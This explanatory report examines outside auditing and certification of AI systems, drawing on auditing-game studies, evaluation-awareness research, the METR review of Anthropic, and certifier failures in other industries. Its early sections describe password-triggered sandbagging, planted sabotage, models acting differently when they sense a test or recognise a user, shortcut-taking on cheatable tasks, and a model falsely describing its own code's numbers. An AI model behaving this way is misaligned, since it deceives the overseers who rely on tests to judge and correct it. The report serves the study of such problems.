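| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote varied passages for the examined model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that wrote opening words for the examined model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| A way to alter internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

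The best tools were black-box ones. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that were easier to audit, but on other models they made little difference or lowered it. These results count against Casper and colleagues' argument but don't refute it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use a tool or to draw the right conclusion from its output, and a skilled person might do better. Results also varied between behaviours. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17.

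Human examiners did badly in a harder test by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that conceal their abilities during tests, known as sandbagging. One team altered five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell the two kinds apart.

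The experts classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly identified all three harmless ones as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, which is fewer than the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Retraining was still useful, because both sandbagging models performed at their full ability after training on a single correct answer from the relevant test. Harmless models sometimes improved as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a certifier who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. She can retrain a copy and measure the result, if the developer allows it. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-based sandbagging may be easier to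 overcome than sandbagging that arises in other ways, and that one team's results cannot establish a reliable detection rate.

Faults that a model does not conceal are easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether a person working with an AI agent could identify models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company but had not trained to hide it. The pair identified all three of these models and wrongly accused neither of two harmless ones.

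False alarms can make an examination of little use. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that when an AI auditor examined an ordinary Llama model, it correctly concluded only about half the time that the model had no hidden quirk. When it was wrong, it tended to report a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit most models.

Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a hidden fault. An examiner finds six of them but also reports a fault in half of the 90 sound models. She clears the other 49 models, four of which are faulty. A model that passes then has about an 8% chance of having a hidden fault, down from 10% before the examination. The detection rate in this example is close to that of the best AuditBench tool, and the false-alarm rate is close to that of the AI auditor, but those two published rates come from different experiments. A real certifier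 could do better or worse, and readers who knew neither of her rates would learn little from her certificate.

Some limits would remain even with much better tools. Theorists have proved that no feasible amount of testing can detect certain kinds of planted behaviour. Training data that passes safety screening can still make a model behave badly.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes good test results harder to interpret. To measure it, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or tasks, and asked which were which. Each model's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and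 0.89, and in each of the three families from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

These figures show what models can do when asked. A model may not make the same judgement unprompted, and it could also answer dishonestly. Internal activity provides some evidence that does not depend on asking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models, and in all of them a simple statistical test on this activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

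Anthropic used its English descriptions for the same purpose. In a test for destructive behaviour while coding, they contained signs of test awareness in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it. They also contained such signs on 26% of problems in a popular programming test, but in under 1% of real conversations. Šekrst and Geld object that the activity might only reflect how artificial the prompts looked. The percentages also don't reliably show absolute levels of awareness. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model expressed openly, partly because they covered a sample of only 50 words or word fragments from each long response.

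*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. This awareness also affects what models do. Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its automated audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the review linked test awareness to a particular choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from an essay, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

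*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that measured how telling a model it is being tested affects cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an obvious way to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment also shows how easily an examiner can miss cheating. The author at first thought that the automated graders had wrongly accused Fable 5.2, because the model had given a false account of the numbers in its own code.

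Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its performance substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered its performance. This may fit the result for Fable 5.2, because the added sentence mentioned what the benchmark measured. In both cases, an examiner who did not know how the model interpreted the test's purpose could easily misread its score.

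### How models treat people they recognise

A model may also behave differently depending on who is examining it. *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, was published by the non-profit laboratory Transluce in August 2026. It used Claude Code, a programming tool that includes the user's e-mail address in the text the model receives. Claude was given tasks unrelated to the user's identity under 280 different user identities: 70 prominent people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans.

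On average, Claude behaved only slightly differently with prominent AI people than with ordinary Americans. With the AI people, it was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would in a moral dilemma, and it put its chance of solving a hard problem 1.5 points lower. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. In the dilemmas, it reasoned before replying to a follow-up question 4 percentage points more often.

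Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary people. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, but 14 points more likely to treat the linguist Emily Bender's that way.

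Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users across 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence in 22 models, with a statistically significant drop in 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, as GLM-4.6 did in 64% of cases. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still changed. A certifier who read these newer models' reasoning would therefore usually find no sign of the effect.

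None of this behaviour was obviously harmful, and a shift of one or two points would seldom change the result of an audit. But the invented employees of AI organisations produced shifts in the same direction as the famous ones, though smaller, so an examiner's work address might affect what she sees. She could use an ordinary-looking account, although models can identify some authors by their writing style alone. It would make sense to repeat important tests under several identities and publish any differences.

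### Whether to sample ordinary use

Chiodo concludes that tests "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it does not recognise that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that sampling random conversations is the answer, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

Chiodo's method, random sampling, is better for measuring how often a known problem occurs. Anthropic warns against treating the failure rates from its own audits as rates in real use, because its auditors search for situations in which a model fails. A random sample of ordinary conversations does not have this bias, and 3,000 conversations without a failure would put the rate below about one in a thousand. Examiners would need access to users' conversations, which raises privacy problems.

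Steinhardt's objection is strongest for rare and serious dangers. A few thousand ordinary conversations might not include any requests for help with a biological weapon, and waiting for one would be reckless. Examiners have to invent such cases before the model is released, even though it may recognise them as tests.

Li and colleagues describe a partial compromise proposed by OpenAI researchers, who take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have a new model write another. This lets them test the new model on realistic messages before anyone uses it. But Li and colleagues found that even after a model rewrote as many as nine messages, the conversation still carried traces of the original model, which affected how much it seemed like a test. The method also covers only situations that have already arisen, so it does not fully answer Steinhardt.

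### What a certifier can honestly sign

A certifier with full access to a loan model could sign a fairly strong statement reporting the model's error rate, any differences between groups of applicants and any mistakes she found in the records. At the second bank, she could even say why the threshold had moved.

Most of what an outside expert can certify about a frontier model concerns the developer and the examination. She can confirm that the developer's published test results are genuine, that the safeguards it describes exist, and that what staff say about the training is consistent with the documents. She can also report which dangerous abilities she looked for and did not find, even after retraining designed to bring them out. If a company claims that it never rewarded its chatbot for keeping people talking, she can check this against the training records.

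An outside examiner cannot honestly certify that a model has no hidden objective, that it never manipulates anyone, or that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Examiners still miss too many planted faults, even when they know there may be something to find.

A certifier could measure her own reliability and publish it. Before the real examination, another team could give her a set of similar models, some with planted faults and some without. She might report on her certificate that she found 7 of 12 planted faults and wrongly reported faults in 2 of 8 sound models. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the score would be only a rough guide. But the public would learn much more from it than from the word "certified", and a certifier who had never taken such a test would have to say so.

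## Whether certifiers paid by developers tell the truth

Sceptics doubt that many developers would hire a certifier who published how many planted faults she had missed. In most certification schemes, the developer chooses the certifier, pays her, agrees the scope of her work and decides what she may see. If she is strict, the developer can find someone more lenient next time. The public cannot tell a strict certifier from a lenient one, because people who cannot inspect a learned system cannot inspect an examination of it either. Diamond's formula includes a term, D, for the cost of keeping a monitor honest, and the sceptics think D may be very large.

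They also object that people read more into a certificate than the examination supports. Suppose the second bank hires a certifier to confirm that its procedure picks the threshold with the fewest mistakes. The procedure does, so she signs. Customers who see "certified" on the bank's website will probably think that 46,000 is a sensible threshold, though nobody has examined whether it is.

Brundage and colleagues favour auditing but accept much of this criticism. When AI developers give outsiders access to unpublished information, it is usually under individually negotiated contracts that the public seldom sees. Developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results, and readers may never learn that an unfavourable finding was softened or withheld.

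Shopping for a certifier can work even if every certifier is honest. Suppose a bank's model has a serious fault, and any one certifier has a 30% chance of missing it. A bank that hires a single certifier has a 30% chance of a clean certificate. If it quietly commissions four independent examinations and publishes only the most favourable, the chance rises to

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

Nobody has lied, but the certificate is now worth very little. It would help if the bank had to disclose every examination it commissioned.

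### Privacy seals on websites

Other industries have used paid certifiers for decades, and researchers have checked some of their work. TRUSTe, one of the best-known certifiers of the early web, charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared popular sites that had the seal with about half a million that did not.

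Edelman judged the sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software entered a different e-mail address in every web form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

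A seal is good news about a site only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, the seal appeared on about 0.17% of trustworthy sites and about 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A well-informed shopper would therefore have trusted a site slightly less for displaying it. Sites with forms and downloads have more ways to fail tests of trustworthiness, but when Edelman compared only sites of that kind, those with the seal were still less likely to be trustworthy.

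Part of the explanation is that TRUSTe's standard was so narrow that a site could send people hundreds of e-mails a week and still qualify. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and registering there led to 485 e-mails a week from a wide variety of senders. TRUSTe had not necessarily broken its own rules by certifying this site, but few visitors would have known the rules. TRUSTe's terms even prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

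Enforcement was also weak. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints after January 2003, and none led it to require changes to a site. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Even if both statements are true, the seal could still be a bad sign if the worst sites were the most eager to apply. But the statements suggest that certification may have improved some sites, which Edelman's comparison could not measure.

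Trustworthy companies founded TRUSTe, partly because they preferred private certification to the threat of government regulation. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among the 61 that had the seal in July 1998, but by January 2006 they made up 3.4% of 1,554. He judged the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. Even so, it is a reason not to judge an AI certification scheme by the first companies to volunteer, which may be more careful than those that join later.

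A competing seal, BBBOnLine, looked better, with only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1%) untrustworthy. It charged nearly as much as TRUSTe but examined applicants more closely, and each had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. However, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads, those with the seal were estimated to be less trustworthy than those without it. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it then closed the programme to new applicants.

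### The PIP breast implants

A false certificate can do serious harm. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants throughout Europe with certification from TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV Austria. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other makes. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sent the company's founder to prison.

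European law let PIP choose and pay its own certifier, TÜV Rheinland, whose job was to assess the company's quality system and the design of the implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit beforehand, so PIP had time to hide the industrial gel. The inspectors did not test the implants or examine the company's business records during those years. A German patient who sued argued that the invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

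TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. It had also done roughly what the rules required. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the patient's case that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

PIP's implants breached their certified specification, so, unlike in the TRUSTe case, the problem was not a lenient standard. The certifier examined the paperwork describing the implants rather than the implants themselves. An AI certifier who reviews a developer's safety policies but never tests its models could make the same mistake. Announced tests have a similar weakness, since the developer can prepare for them.

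### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether anything can be done about this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly audit since 1996. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licences for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its auditor, and the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable.

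*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees ($900) |
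| Rechecks | None that auditors expected | A random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the rechecks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the experiment, they also repeated some readings at ordinary plants so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

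The ordinary audits greatly understated airborne dust pollution. Auditors reported that only 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, which show compliance without looking suspiciously good, for 73% of plants. The engineers found readings in that range at only 19%.

A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so an auditor who charged 24,000 had probably not taken all the measurements. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their least demanding audit would cost at least $300,000, so a certifier who offered to examine a frontier developer for a tenth of that would deserve the same suspicion.

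The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and they reported more honestly under the new rules than under the old. This largely rules out the explanation that better auditors had joined the reformed scheme, since the same auditors were working under different incentives.

Plants with reformed audits also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the proportion of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants with ordinary audits, and the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The effect on the auditors' honesty is therefore better established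 than the size of the effect on pollution.

### What made auditors honest

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the rechecks if plants could still choose their auditors, and without rechecks a plant could bribe an auditor who had been assigned to it at random. They could examine only the reward for accuracy separately, and not experimentally. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the reward began.

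Who pays a certifier affects whether it tells the truth but does not determine it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business to lose. But BBBOnLine, which took fees from the websites it certified, seems to have done no worse than chance, and possibly better.

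Rechecking certifiers' work may matter at least as much. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could work for one plant and threatened to revoke dishonest auditors' licences, but these rules achieved little while nobody repeated the measurements. TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' own reports and users' complaints. TÜV Rheinland did not test PIP's implants, and for years no one else found the fraud.

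### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies are now trying a different arrangement, in which outside examiners work alongside the staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He wanted the industry to slow down and the evaluators to confirm that it had. Anthropic committed to the arrangement at once, and he called on governments to require it of other companies.

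Amodei wants outside evaluators for a reason close to the sceptics' own. Anthropic publishes reports on its models that run to hundreds of pages, but, as he says, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singles out this remark as an important concession. Evaluators working in the company's offices might learn what it had omitted.

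He mentions as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But they act for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot replace them with more agreeable ones. Under its voluntary commitment, Anthropic picks its evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement.

Critics think evaluators' closeness to developers is itself a danger. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that evaluators who have a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than documents, which fits a little awkwardly with his warning. Auditors who get to know a development team well seem bound to run some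 risk of coming to like it.

Psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial. The Gujarat experiment is somewhat reassuring, since the same firms became much more honest once their incentives changed. But those auditors visited each plant for about three days a year, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an evaluator would behave while sharing an office with a company's researchers for months.

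The critics also object to the terms of publication. Amodei said that Anthropic would keep the right to redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo replied that a company that reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". "Proprietary" could cover almost anything a company has not published.

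In October Anthropic announced that the non-profit evaluator METR had begun to receive this kind of access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others. Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

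The first large test of these promises came in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to find and correct their faults. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

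METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The calculation behind this used a capability index, on which Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

In a companion review, METR also checked what Anthropic's August risk report had told the public about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two described as plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator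 implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's safety policy attached consequences to a threshold, so even the small difference between 1.97 and 2 could matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but adds that those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader who saw only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

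This is evidence against the simplest version of the sceptics' case. METR publicly contradicted its host on a sensitive subject, and could do so only because it had seen the private report. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small, imprecisely worded staff survey. These reviews show no sign that working closely with Anthropic had made METR timid by November, though capture might take longer than eleven weeks.

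The fears about redaction proved better founded. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the three categories in Amodei's proposal. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

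That reason is hard to dismiss, because someone who believes that AI is advancing too fast should not want to publish methods for speeding it up. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which reason was behind a particular redaction. Edwards's distinction between technical and commercial questions does not hold here, because the same piece of information can be both.

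These redactions are still much better than the false readings in Gujarat. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they cannot check METR's judgement, which mattered a great deal here. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. For instance, when it included other developers' models in one of its published calculations, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or that its models were less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

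Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned of this problem in September. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. An accountant can keep a client's books confidential because accountants agree on how to read them, but when experts still disagree about what the evidence means, more of them need to see it.

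Cotra is right about questions as open as this one. Her objection is weaker for plain matters of fact, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported or whether a safeguard was switched on. An evaluator can settle those confidentially, and most people would accept the answer. For other questions, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public see a redacted report while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator receive the full version. That would let someone outside the company check whether the redactions were justified.

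### A shortage of auditors

A thorough examination also takes a lot of skilled labour. METR needed two and a half people for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, to examine one subject at one company. If five leading developers each needed ten such assessments a year, the total would be 1,375 person-weeks, or about 30 people working full time. Those people would be hard to find, because each must understand the training of frontier models well enough to challenge the people who do it, and the developers want to hire the same experts. Chiodo's rule that an audit team should match the development team role for role would require many more.

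A shortage of experts seems to be a bigger obstacle than money, at least for METR, the best-known evaluator. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Training an expert takes longer than raising money, and some measures that protect auditors' independence make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues want people to wait before moving between developers and auditors. This would discourage auditors from going easy on a future employer, but it would also keep some of the most knowledgeable people out of the work.

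A shortage of certifiers also makes them easier to influence in other ways. A certifier with too few staff may rely on the developer's own account, much as TRUSTe did with its applicants. Assigning auditors at random is also difficult when there are very few to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to join the reformed scheme than the researchers needed. By contrast, few organisations could replace METR at short notice, and evaluators with different specialities cannot simply take over each other's work.

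### Which of the Gujarat reforms AI has adopted

Supporters of certification can fairly reply that Gujarat's auditors were extremely corrupt, and that changing their incentives corrected most of the problem within two years. The sceptics have shown that certifiers often fail under bad incentives, which is a reason to change the incentives before giving up on certifiers. So far, however, very little of what worked in Gujarat has been adopted for frontier AI. Some American states have passed laws on auditors' independence, but most of the specific reforms are still only proposals.

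| Reform in Gujarat | Closest equivalent in frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the plant assigned the auditor | Anthropic chose its own evaluators. It has proposed a law under which evaluators would be rated and assigned. |
| A central fund paid | No such fund exists, but METR took no payment from Anthropic. |
| Other experts repeated a random sample of the work | Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors. |
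| Accurate auditors earned more | None |

According to The Decoder, the proposed law would also require the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. Its system for rating and assigning evaluators is meant to stop companies from picking the most lenient ones, and is the closest thing to Gujarat's random assignment. Anthropic deserves credit for proposing a rule that would limit its own choice, but it could let someone else choose its evaluators now, before the law passes.

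METR's refusal of payment achieves much of what Gujarat's central fund did, since the company it examines cannot threaten to withhold a fee. But METR still depends on companies for access. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free use of their models. If a company took offence at a review and withdrew access, METR could no longer do this kind of work there. A legal right of access would protect it better than any rule about fees.

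Rechecking is the reform most worth copying, but it is harder to apply to AI in one respect. Two teams of engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, whereas METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. A bonus for agreeing with a second examiner could therefore reward evaluators for guessing what that examiner would report.

AI certifiers are easier to test than pollution auditors, because researchers can plant a fault in a copy of a model without harming anyone. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to keep a monitor honest by secretly changing something and seeing whether she reports it. They couldn't reasonably release extra pollution from a factory to test its auditor, so they relied on repeated measurements. With AI, someone other than the developer could mix faulty copies into a certifier's ordinary work without telling her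 which they were, and pay her more for finding the faults and for clearing the sound models.

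## What the laws on outside checking require and what they have achieved

Lawmakers required outside checks on AI systems before anyone had worked out how to keep the certifiers honest. New York City began enforcing compulsory audits of some hiring tools in July 2023, and the European Union's audit rules for the largest online platforms took effect a month later. These two schemes now have a record, but most of the others date from 2026 or do not apply yet, so the main evidence about them is their wording.

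### Bias audits of hiring tools

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or the vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

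The audit consists largely of one calculation, which the auditor makes for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 48 of 150 women. The rates are 40% and 32%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 satisfies this law by publishing the figure, although a rejected candidate could cite that figure in a discrimination suit.

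The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or show that the tool picks good employees. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools its data with data from the vendor's other customers. Suppose ten employers with equal numbers of applicants use a tool that selects 40% of men at each employer. It also selects 40% of women at nine of them, but only 10% at the tenth. The pooled rate for women is 37%, which gives a high impact ratio of about 0.93, even though the ratio at the tenth employer is 0.25.

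Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students examine the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

The other employers may have been obeying the law. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, outweigh every other factor, or override conclusions people drew from other factors. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies and doesn't have to tell anyone. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The good results are also hard to interpret, because an employer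 with an embarrassing ratio has a motive to decide that the law does not apply.

Enforcement has been weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two in about two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation, though each day of unlawful use counts separately.

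*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, concludes that the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the law for *Auditing Work* (2024) and heard that auditors struggled to get data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The auditors were only part of the problem, because no audit was available in most of the cases that Wright and colleagues examined.

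### Audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission publishes a list of them, so they cannot easily claim to be exempt. Each must pay for an outside audit every year and give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and cannot work for it for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result.

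The audit covers most of the platform's duties under the Act, from handling complaints to offering a feed that does not rely on profiling. One of these duties is to assess each year how the service might harm elections, public debate and children, and to reduce those risks. The auditor judges whether the platform has done this properly but does not have to measure the harm independently. A platform could therefore pass without anyone running an experiment like the one in which Gauthier and colleagues switched people between two feeds on X.

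The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The first reports appeared in late 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion even though the auditor found that they had complied with most of their duties. The overall opinion is a poor guide to how serious the faults are, and readers have to go through a very long report to find out.

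A platform that receives anything less than a positive opinion has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. The platform gives the Commission the full audit but may remove confidential information from the public version. A bad audit carries no automatic penalty, but the Commission can investigate and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The audits did not prompt the first such fine. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its misleading blue ticks, its inadequate archive of advertisements and the obstacles it had created for researchers. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023 and set out these charges in July 2024, months before the first audits appeared. The audits may have led platforms to correct other faults, but this is hard to establish because all the large platforms became subject to audits at about the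 same time. The Gujarat experiment could measure the effect of better audits only because half of the plants stayed under the old system.

Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann warned in 2024, before the first reports came out, that traditional audit firms would reduce an ambitious idea to standard procedures. They had some reason to worry, because the Act requires measures to be "reasonable" and "proportionate" without specifying how to assess either, and the platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Accounting firms know how to check a complaints procedure but have no comparable method for finding out whether a feed has damaged public debate, so the audits are probably least reliable on the duty most related to manipulation.

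### When the EU AI Act requires an outsider

The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, school admissions, policing and credit scoring. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. For most of these systems, the Act doesn't require an outside check. The developer assesses its own system and signs a declaration of conformity, as the second bank could do for the loan model it built.

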